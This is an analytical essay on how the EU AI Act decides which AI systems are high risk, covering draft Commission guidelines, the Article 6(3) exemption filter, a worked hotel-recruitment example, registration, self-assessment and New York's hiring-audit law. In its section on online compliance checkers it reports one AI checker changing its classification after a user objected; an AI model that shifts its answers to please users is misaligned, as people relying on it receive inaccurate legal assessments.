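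Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can summarise any document a customer uploads. The company's website advertises help with "any task in any department", and its terms don't rule out recruitment. A manager could upload 80 CVs and ask for the best five. Under the draft, the chatbot is high risk even if no customer has ever done this.

The company now adds a clause to its terms that forbids using the chatbot to rank job applicants, but the chatbot is still high risk because the company keeps a sales video in which a personnel manager uses it to compare candidates. To leave the tier, the company would have to drop the video and exclude recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and the other listed uses in its terms, manual, contracts and advertising. If a supermarket chain then ranked applicants with the chatbot, the chain would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and could take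 on the provider's duties.

The software is the same in each case, but the likelihood that customers will use it for hiring differs, as does who is responsible if they do. Clearly excluding hiring may discourage some customers from using the software that way. It may also leave a customer such as a supermarket responsible for documenting the risks of a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed tools are high risk, and thinks avoiding it may be difficult. It says companies ask about the status of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Many providers advertise such tools for recruitment, legal research and decisions in public bodies.

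BSA, which represents software companies, wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and keep intended purpose as the test. The objection has some basis in the Act, which treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose. That distinction largely disappears if a provider is taken to intend every use it could have foreseen. But deleting the sentence would change less than BSA might hope, because the words "in particular" make it only an example of the main rule, about broad marketing without consistent exclusions, which would remain.

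The best argument for paragraph 12 is that a test based only on the provider's stated intentions would be easy to evade. A company could sell a recruitment tool as a general assistant, exclude recruitment in one line of its terms, and avoid the high-risk tier while its salespeople demonstrated the tool to personnel departments. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, another law firm's commentary, takes the draft as a warning that such exclusions will fail unless the provider gives them real substance. This argument justifies examining a provider's marketing rather than relying on its disclaimer. It is weaker when the provider has never promoted a high-risk use and has only failed to list the ones it does not want.

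The rest of the draft also tends towards a wide high-risk tier, a conclusion that Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) draws from more than 130 pages of examples. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) adds that the draft covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed. Both are law firms with clients to advise, but a civil society group has also criticised the draft. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe warned that several examples could lead to inconsistent application of the law.

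If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, the existing counts may be too low. The appliedAI Institute for Europe finished its study before the draft appeared, and classified 14 of 111 generative AI startups as high risk. If the rule made a quarter of the other 97 high risk, the high-risk share of all classified startups would rise from 25% to about 30%. Most of those startups could probably avoid this by describing their products more narrowly, so the rule may mainly change product manuals.

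The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covered several other Commission measures but no final guidelines. Paragraph 12 therefore still appears to be a proposal, and the Commission could drop or soften it.

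### Does the category follow danger?

Both appliedAI studies examined only what the law covered. They didn't test whether the systems they classified as high risk were dangerous, so their figures can't show whether the tier is too wide.

In some places the list clearly follows what is at stake. The institute noted that software for predicting repairs may be lower risk in a factory but high risk in critical infrastructure such as wind turbines, where a failure could affect many more people. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage loses more than someone refused a premium credit card, and DLA Piper reports that the draft guidelines treat mortgages and bank accounts as essential services, but not premium cards.

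Some legal scholars object that the legislators never showed how they chose the list. The Act contains criteria for adding uses to Annex III later, but no accompanying document explains how the legislators applied them to the eight areas already there. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged at the time that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the national governments then added areas during negotiations, with little explanation. In these scholars' view, the list is a political compromise that covers harmless tools, such as a program that finds duplicate records, merely because someone uses them in a listed area. Providers can apply the filter to such tools, but they have to justify doing so.

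The same critics argue that the Act lacks a proper comparison of risks and benefits. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer accept certain risks if a device's benefits outweigh them. Under the AI Act, benefit is only one of many factors the Commission must consider when it adds a use to the high-risk list. A system that sometimes makes unfair decisions may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and heavy duties could keep it off the market.

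Compliance costs could greatly affect the size of the tier. Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 study for the Commission, estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one product. The earlier example assumed a cost of €20,000 and a harm of €1 million, so a group of systems belonged in the tier once 2% of them were dangerous. At €216,000, that threshold rises to about 22%. It would be lower for later products, which would presumably cost less, and for harms far worse than €1 million. To do this calculation for each listed use, a legislator would have had to find out what share of its systems cause harm.

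*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* supports part of the criticism. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which suggests that risk can be calculated. But the paper found that the Commission had presented no specific method for calculating it, from the 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The general principles in the May 2026 draft do not provide one either.

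Without a set method for measuring risk, the same system can look safe or dangerous. Suppose a program wrongly rejects one job applicant in 10,000. The probability of harm is 0.01% per decision, but if the program handles 50,000 applicants a year, it is more than 99% likely to wrongly reject at least one. The Act does not specify which figure to use. A company could also collect little data on harm, find no cases and put the probability at zero. The paper calls such choices "risk hacking".

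Which systems count as high risk also depends on how a regulator combines probability with severity. Take one system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing €10 million of harm, and another with a 40% chance of causing €500 of harm. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of €100 for the first and €200 for the second, so a threshold of €150 would put only the second in the top tier. A regulator who began by looking for harms above €100,000 would pick only the first.

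*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk* argues that the Act follows the second approach, which it calls "severity-first". Annex III lists uses that can seriously damage people's rights, and the filter then removes systems that are unlikely to do so. This is a reasonable defence of a list drawn up without statistics, because the value of a fair trial can't be quantified and the worst harms are often too rare to measure. The approach also explains why the tier includes some systems that will never hurt anyone. But this is an interpretation of the finished law, and it doesn't show that legislators compared the severity of the uses they listed with that of the uses they left out.

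The paper also partly answers the complaint about benefits. The Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, which suggests that legislators did weigh a system's purpose against its harm. But that example comes from the list of banned practices, so it is little evidence of whether they made the same comparison for credit scoring or exam marking.

In paragraph 2 of the draft guidelines, the Commission says the listed uses are "limited and proportionate" and cover only systems that pose a significant risk. Its web page on the AI Act also describes most AI systems as posing limited or no risk. "Limited" is plausible if it means a minority of AI systems, since even the startup study put three quarters of companies outside the tier. Proportionality is harder to establish because it depends on how much harm the duties prevent, which the Commission's forecast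 of 5% to 15% does not measure. The claim that the category covers only systems with a significant risk is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 12, under which a chatbot could count as high risk because its maker advertised it too broadly.

The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and can add or remove uses if the conditions in the Act are met. It can therefore narrow a category that turns out to be too wide, provided it learns which of the listed uses cause harm.

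## Does a broad category turn oversight into disputes about who belongs in it?

A provider can try to move its own system out of the tier at any time, without waiting for the Commission's yearly review. It has good reason to, because most of the Act's duties apply only to systems in the tier. Suppose, with invented figures, that full compliance would cost a company €200,000. For €30,000, it could instead hire lawyers and reword its product so that the system seems to fall outside the tier. If a regulator has a 10% chance of finding out, and would then impose a €300,000 fine on top of the compliance bill, avoiding the tier costs €80,000 on average (€30,000 + 10% × €500,000). That is €120,000 less than complying, and avoidance would remain cheaper until the chance of detection reached 34%.

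The same company might instead spend €50,000 on better testing and halve the number of people its software wrongly rejects. That may please customers and prevent lawsuits, but the system would stay in the tier and the company would have the same duties.

A company can legitimately move its product out of the category. If it removes the feature that ranks applicants, the risk falls along with the duties, as legislators intended. Oversight suffers when the company changes only the product's description, or splits the product into parts, and customers go on using it as before.

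### The Article 6(3) filter

The Article 6(3) filter is the official way out for systems on the Annex III list. It isn't open to AI that is high risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Commission explains the filter's four conditions in its draft guidelines of May 2026. A system needs to meet only one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
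- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a written decision.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A program that spots oddities in a teacher's marking is the standard example.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that apply to a claim for benefits.

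The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It has to write down its reasons before sale and show them to a market surveillance authority on request, but no authority has to approve them first. An authority can later re-examine the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties.

A provider can't use the filter if its system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will resign would be.

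The Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It adds that there is no separate test of whether a system poses a significant risk. So a system that meets a condition can leave the tier even if some risk remains, while a system that meets none has to stay in it, however safe it is.

A good argument for leaving out a risk test is that there is no set method for calculating risk, so a regulator would have to argue with every provider about its figures. An inspector can more easily check whether a program ranks people than whether it harms one person in 10,000. But without a risk test, a provider can't get out of the tier by making its system safer, only by changing what the system does or how the provider describes it.

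### One recruitment tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells software to hotels for handling job applications. Annex III covers recruitment, which in the draft includes everything from finding candidates to signing the contract, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026). The company therefore needs the filter to avoid the high-risk duties.

The first version converts CVs to a common format and marks duplicates. It doesn't assess applicants for the receptionist job, so it performs a narrow procedural task without profiling anyone, and the company can declare it exempt. Freshfields reports that the Commission would also exempt a program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's instructions.

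The company then adds a feature that labels each application "relevant" or "less relevant", which makes the system high risk. The label is a value judgement, so the task is no longer narrow and procedural. It isn't preparatory either, because the program now evaluates each applicant instead of supplying general background. Nobody has assessed the applicants yet, so there is no finished human work to improve or to compare with earlier decisions. The program also predicts how well people would do the job. That is profiling, which would rule out the filter even if one of the conditions applied.

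To get out of the tier again, the company requires a hotel manager to approve every rejection. The system stays high-risk, because the Commission says a provider can't exempt a system just by adding a person to the process, since human oversight is already one of the duties for high-risk systems.

Finally, the company drops the labels and sells a different feature, which examines recruiters' completed decisions and flags those that depart from the hotel's usual practice. This could qualify as detecting patterns if someone reviews the flags properly. But if the program also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and the company loses the exemption. The Commission's draft contains a very similar example.

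Most of the danger in this product comes from the labels, so the line is sensible here, but it is harder to defend in other cases. The format converter might garble foreign qualifications and deprive hundreds of people of an interview, yet it could still leave the tier because its intended task is clerical. A labelling program would have to stay in the tier even if years of testing had shown it to be fairer than hotel managers.

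The profiling rule also limits how much the filter can narrow an overbroad list. Software that assesses job applicants, borrowers or pupils nearly always evaluates them as individuals, so in those areas the filter will mostly remove clerical tools and leave assessment tools on the list, whether they are safe or dangerous.

### Linked components and AI agents

The company could try to keep its ranking feature by splitting it up. One component would extract each applicant's years of experience, another would sort applicants by that number, and a third would invite the first 20 to interview. The company could describe each component as clerical, although together they determine who gets an interview.

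The Commission's draft would block this by treating linked components as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. An exemption for a single component would then no longer apply. The draft would treat AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of actions with little supervision, the same way if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A component can stay outside the tier only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision. A program that scans old applications for an archive would probably stay outside, but not if it also supplied the sorting component with scans.

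The draft describes this rule in two ways. One paragraph applies it to agents only when their actions jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph could deny the exemption to any listed system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever the agents are doing. On the broader reading, the CV converter could lose its exemption once a hotel connected it to an office assistant that also books meetings. Many clerical tools could return to the high-risk tier this way as companies give agents more work.

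The rule is also easier to apply when one company sells all the components. If a hotel buys a converter from one firm and a sorter from another and connects them itself, the sellers may not know what the combination does. The hotel could then take on the provider's duties for a system it only partly understands. The Act generally requires the original seller to help by providing documentation and technical access. But the official amendments, copied in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempt sellers that clearly specify that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one, so cautious sellers have good reason to include that term.

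### Should exempted systems appear in a public register?

Legislators have argued about the filter since they negotiated the Act in 2023. Industry groups wanted one because the Commission's original proposal made every system with a listed use high risk, including clerical ones. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a provider claiming an exemption should notify the national authority, which would have three months to object. That September, more than 100 civil society organisations asked legislators to drop the filter in a statement titled *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*. They argued that companies would be judging their own systems, that authorities lacked the staff to catch careless companies, and that those companies would gain an advantage over responsible ones.

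The final Act kept the filter but dropped the advance notification. Instead, providers had to document their reasoning and register each exempted system in a public EU database.

The duty to register exempted systems had not yet taken effect when the Commission proposed removing it on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden on products that posed no significant risk, echoing businesses' wider complaint about the Act's paperwork. Rights groups replied that without a public entry, nobody outside a company would know it had exempted itself. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change in a joint opinion in January 2026, warning that it would encourage providers to claim exemptions they didn't deserve.

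Parliament and the national governments kept registration in their deal of 7 May 2026. The final text of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. They still have to describe the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on. A journalist could learn that the company says its hotel program performs a narrow procedural task, but not why the company thinks so. A regulator can still ask for the full assessment.

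The cost argument for ending registration was weak, because a provider has to write the assessment anyway and could copy a summary into a form in minutes. Companies may have been more worried about publicity, since rivals and campaigners can use the entries to decide which systems to examine. Inspectors can too, which is the best reason to keep registration. An inspector who found 40 hiring tools registered as doing narrow procedural work could compare those claims with the companies' advertising.

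But the register includes only systems that their providers admit are on the Annex III list. A provider that denies its software is meant for recruitment doesn't have to register it or write an assessment. These duties may therefore push the least scrupulous companies to deny that their systems are on the list at all.

### How reliably do people classify AI systems?

Some misclassification is honest error, and nobody has published a good estimate of how common it is under the final Act. In *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hanif (2023) had 16 people classify AI systems under a draft of the Act, first using only its text and then using a decision tree, a series of questions leading to an answer. Accuracy, speed and agreement were slightly better with the tree, though practice could explain some of this because everyone used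 it second. Lawyers agreed with one another more than non-lawyers did, but both groups struggled with borderline cases.

A larger study used the final Act but didn't measure accuracy. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) asked 78 employees of a global company to classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them, who each brought a real system from their own work. Some couldn't tell whether their software met the Act's definition of AI, and several misread the questions about banned practices because they thought about how the system might be misused instead of what it was for. Ten answered a follow-up survey, and only half of those felt confident using the questionnaire on their own.

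The other 67 worked unobserved, and 21 of them had trouble with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether another EU product law required an outside check. An engineer may need to know the details of laws on toys, lifts or medical devices to answer it. The company had more than 100,000 employees, so its staff probably had more help available than staff at a small firm, although the study tested them without it.

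Companies without lawyers may turn to free online compliance checkers. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 of these, chosen from 45, in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). They wrote six test cases, including a program that screens CVs, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and ran them through the eight checkers that used questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They didn't set a definitive answer for every case, because the legal answer can depend on further facts, so the study has no error rates.

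It does show how a checker can go wrong. One checker, a customised version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the checker ran on one OpenAI model, but correctly classified it as high risk when the checker ran on a newer one. In another conversation, a checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a checker that changes its answer when users object may also do so when they are wrong. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only certain police uses. A private company whose system did this could get past that question only by denying it.

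None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues warn that users could leave out facts or retry until they got a lower tier, but they don't report any company doing this. One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so even honest mistakes could affect many products.

In the same study, ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules on which systems are high risk, but only four or five covered each of the main technical duties, such as managing risks, checking data and ensuring accuracy. This fits the worry that companies concentrate on classification at the expense of safety work, but the evidence is weak because classification has to come first, is easier to turn into a questionnaire, and is all that some of the checkers are meant to cover.

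Official guidance can settle some disputes for everyone at once, including appliedAI's question about whether banks' anti-money-laundering software counts as law enforcement. The Commission's draft guidelines now include the example of an accounting firm that runs such software to meet its own legal duties. The firm is acting on its own behalf, so the software isn't high risk under the law enforcement category. If the final guidelines keep this answer, banks won't each need legal advice on the question.

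Narrowing a category can start new disputes. The narrower definition of a safety component still includes software whose failure would be dangerous. Freshfields gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion. A boiler manufacturer may still need an engineer and a lawyer to decide whether its software meets the new definition.

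### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried a rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

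These numbers may reflect exemptions as well as disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 35%, even if the score often decides who gets the job. Nobody outside the company can see those weights, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to say so.

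The other 373 employers could have been breaking the law, using tools in ways the law didn't cover, or not using such tools at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding no audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The share of covered employers that failed to publish an audit could therefore be anywhere from zero, if the law applied only to the 18 that published one, to about 95%, if it applied to all 391.

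The published audits have a similar problem. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that threshold. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

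Local Law 144 covers one city, a few kinds of decision and only tools that dominate those decisions, so its problems can't be blamed on an overbroad category. A wider definition, such as any software that scores applicants, would have left employers less to argue about, but it would have required audits of tools that hardly affect who gets hired. New York could also have kept its narrow definition and required employers to state publicly when they used a scoring tool but considered themselves exempt. Investigators could then have distinguished employers that claimed an exemption from those that published nothing.

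## Who checks high-risk AI systems, and does the checking become paperwork?

New York's law required the employers it covered to use an independent auditor. But under the AI Act, the providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own products, and a regulator may never examine them.

### A recruitment tool on its way to market

The hotel recruitment program that labels applicants "relevant" or "less relevant" stays in the high-risk tier because the filter doesn't exempt it. Suppose its maker accepts this and tries to comply.

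The company begins with risk management. It lists the foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, tests the program and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung point out in *The European Union's AI Act* that this leaves a lot to the company, because the Act sets no method for measuring risk and doesn't say how much remaining risk is acceptable. If the program wrongly marks down 3% of good applicants, the company decides whether 3% is low enough.

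The company also has to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The program must keep automatic logs, come with instructions and let a hotel manager understand and overrule it. The company describes all this in its technical documentation. It needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

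The company then carries out the conformity assessment, which for this product is a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that the documentation shows the program does too, and that it built the program as the documentation describes. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation or run the program. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that shows a product meets EU requirements, registers the program in the EU database and starts selling it.

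The law presumes that a company complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Smuha and Yeung expect these standards to become binding in practice, which would let private committees decide much of what the Act requires. They add that if a company claims to follow a standard but makes no attempt to, nobody will know until an authority investigates.

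| Step | Who does the work | Who else looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing | Provider | Nobody, unless an authority asks for the records |
| Technical documentation | Provider | Nobody, unless an authority asks for it |
| Internal conformity assessment | Provider | Nobody |
| Declaration and registration | Provider | Anyone can read the database entry, but nobody has to approve it |
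| Everyday use | Hotel (deployer) | Applicants who ask for an explanation |
| Incident report or complaint | Provider, hotel or applicant | A market surveillance authority, if it takes up the case |

### After the sale

The provider has to monitor the program while it is in use and report serious incidents. A rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and, if the decision was serious enough, ask the hotel to explain the program's role in it. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

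An authority investigating a system can demand the documentation and the data, and in exceptional cases the source code. Smuha and Yeung argue that an authority can evaluate a system only if it already has good reason to think the system presents a risk. That reading may be too narrow, because the EU's general market surveillance law also applies, and under it authorities check documents and product samples without waiting for a complaint. But no authority has to examine any particular system, or to do so by a set date.

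Complaints are a poor way to find bias. Suppose the program labels 40% of men "relevant" but only 30% of equally qualified women. Out of 1,000 women, it labels 700 "less relevant", 100 more than if it treated them like men. Each of the 700 sees an ordinary rejection, and 600 would have been rejected anyway. The bias shows up only in the overall figures, which the applicants don't have.

Under the amended law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company that first sells a system before the high-risk duties begin can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. If the maker of the hotel program first sells it on 1 December 2027, it can sell the same version to every hotel in Europe with no conformity assessment, while a competitor that starts two days later must go through the full process. Many programs will lose the exemption as their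 makers update them, but until then a company has a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor.

### How ready are the regulators?

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

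By 17 June 2026, nine EU countries had named both authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. Another 12 had named one of the two, or had draft laws or announcements, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had named neither. Of the five most populous members, only Italy was among the nine. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were still working on their laws, some of which may have passed since.

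A country can name an authority without giving it everything it needs. Ireland is one of the nine, but Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) lists it among ten countries whose laws on the authorities' powers and penalties were still proposals in June. Denmark is also one of the nine because of a law in force since August 2025. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark had not named its national oversight body and had no route for complaints. The Danish law may cover only part of the Act.

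All 27 EU countries have listed the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, most of which already existed. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies have to request a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets them ask the company directly. In a country with no market surveillance authority, bodies without that direct right have nobody to ask for the documents.

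Journalists usually quote staff figures for EU units, but a national authority would normally check a system such as a hotel recruitment program. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI Office's safety unit. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff and money but sets no minimum. Neither the Commission's list nor the Future of Life Institute's table gives their staff numbers, so readers can't use these sources to estimate how many systems a country could inspect each year.

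Notified bodies, which need designation under the AI Act to carry out outside assessments, are at an early stage too. Legislators did not add the codes that define what each body may assess until July 2026. Bodies already approved under product safety laws can, on certain conditions, assess AI in products covered by those laws for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties for regulated products begin, so these bodies will need designation under the Act by the time the assessments become compulsory. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the shortage of notified bodies affects only biometrics.

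The standards are also late. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The hotel program's maker can therefore follow a recognised standard for organising its procedures, but not yet for checking its data or measuring accuracy.

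### Why did the EU postpone the duties?

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original first deadline.

The delay looks like an example of Mendeloff's argument that strict rules take longer to put in place, but strictness alone can't explain it. The lighter transparency duties mostly kept their original date of August 2026, but most of the Act's bans, which are its strictest rules, took effect in February 2025, before anything else. The bans cover few systems, and companies don't need technical standards or assessment bodies to obey them.

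Legislators blamed the late standards, guidance and national authorities, and said these delays would make compliance much more expensive. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a similar explanation. The deadlines were missed, but the lack of standards didn't delay every part of the Act. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. Companies that make these models use a code of practice instead. A few large companies and one central regulator can manage with a code more easily than thousands of companies and 27 national systems. The breadth of the high-risk tier probably made the missing standards harder to work around, though this is only one comparison.

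The breadth of the high-risk tier may also have slowed the standards, because the same requirements have to work for exam marking, credit scoring and border control. But some of the difficulty would remain even if the tier were narrow. The experts who write technical standards are mostly engineers and computer scientists, and Smuha and Yeung doubt that they know enough about fundamental rights. A committee writing a standard for recruitment software alone would still have to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

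The breadth of the high-risk tier is harder to blame for the delays in appointing national authorities. Ireland shared market surveillance among 15 existing bodies and Finland also used several, yet both finished before most other countries. Belgium expected to rely mainly on its telecoms regulator but had not appointed any authority by June 2026.

Worries about competitiveness also played a part. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that these worries had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Businesses wanted relief, and the appliedAI Institute's startup study had recommended a delay. The amending regulation's other changes are better evidence. Legislators also narrowed the high-risk tier, simplified some duties, and moved most requirements for AI in machinery into the machinery law. These changes don't make the standards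 arrive any sooner, and new dates would have been enough if missing standards had been the only problem.

Industry didn't get everything it wanted, since the same regulation kept the register of exempted systems and added a new ban. Legislators may have postponed the duties because the standards and authorities weren't ready on time, but concern about competitiveness better explains why they also relaxed some of those duties. Any estimate of how much the tier's size added to the delay is still a guess.

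### How compliance turns into paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often test an organisation's internal systems instead of its products. Procedures and records are easy to inspect, so organisations produce more of them. Smuha and Yeung apply this argument to the AI Act and give the example of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone and whose implants went to about 40,000 women in France. A respected German notified body had certified the implants under a procedure in which it audited PIP's quality management system and didn't have to inspect the implants.

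The AI Act's outside assessment for biometrics also centres on quality management and technical documentation. Its one safeguard against a repeat of PIP is that a notified body must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

Auditors who rely on documents can also favour whoever has the most documents. Smuha and Yeung cite a study of Indonesian palm oil plantations in which auditors treated the company's documents as the best evidence. Villagers who disputed the company's account could point to local markers, but the auditors considered their lack of documents a lack of evidence. A rejected job applicant would be in much the same position against a provider with extensive compliance documents.

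The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers set up anti-discrimination offices and written procedures to show that they were complying, whether or not these changed how they treated people. This practice is often called symbolic compliance. Edelman and colleagues later found that federal judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence that an employer did not discriminate.

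The AI Act seems open to the same problem. Terms such as "acceptable" risk and "appropriate" accuracy are vague, so companies have room to decide what compliance looks like. American judges gradually came to defer to employers' procedures, whereas the AI Act makes similar deference official by presuming that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard. Edelman didn't think these structures were always empty, though. An anti-discrimination office employs people who may start to push for real changes, and a company's AI compliance team might do the same.

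### What the requirements are about

One way to test the box-ticking argument is to count what the Act requires. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the technical requirements for high-risk systems into 87 obligations. Four AI engineers and researchers classified each obligation as addressing a risk source specific to AI (such as biased training data), requiring a process, or requiring a document. When they disagreed, the study used a majority vote that gave more weight to confident answers.

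| Subject | Obligations | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Information for deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

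More than two thirds of the obligations are about processes or documents. This seems to support the critics, but the count gives every obligation the same weight, whether it is giving the provider's contact details or making sure the training data represent the people the system will judge.

None of the risk management rules count as addressing AI-specific risks, because they require a company to look for risks without naming any. But they also require the company to test the system, which may be the most useful safety work it does. Excluding these rules raises the share of obligations about AI-specific risks from 31% to 39% (27 of 69). Fourteen of the 20 documentation obligations concern the instructions for deployers. These instructions are useful beyond inspections, since a hotel manager who reads that the program is unreliable for applicants with foreign qualifications can act on that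 information.

Sorting the obligations also took judgement. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers' agreement was 0.69 overall but only 0.61 on which obligations addressed AI-specific risks. All four reviewers worked at the same institution, and lawyers might have sorted the obligations differently. Most of the paper's authors work only for Siemens, which sells the kind of industrial technology the Act regulates.

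Schnitzer and colleagues identify a gap that matters for safety. They found 40 AI-specific risk sources in the requirements, but no explicit mention of distribution shift, which occurs when a system receives data unlike its training data. For example, a recruitment program trained on experienced hotel staff might misjudge people changing careers. The company still has to look for this under the general duty to find foreseeable risks, but it could overlook the problem because no requirement specifically mentions it.

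### Does self-assessment work?

The high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody can yet compare compliance files with how well the systems work, but an earlier trial provides some evidence. Before the Commission proposed the Act, its expert group on AI tested a voluntary list of questions that included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Smuha and Yeung, who both worked with the group, report that participants generally did not understand what such an assessment involved. Their observation is informal, they are critical of the Act, and companies may take more care once the law requires it. Still, people who don't understand a rights assessment are likely to do it poorly, even if they are trying to comply.

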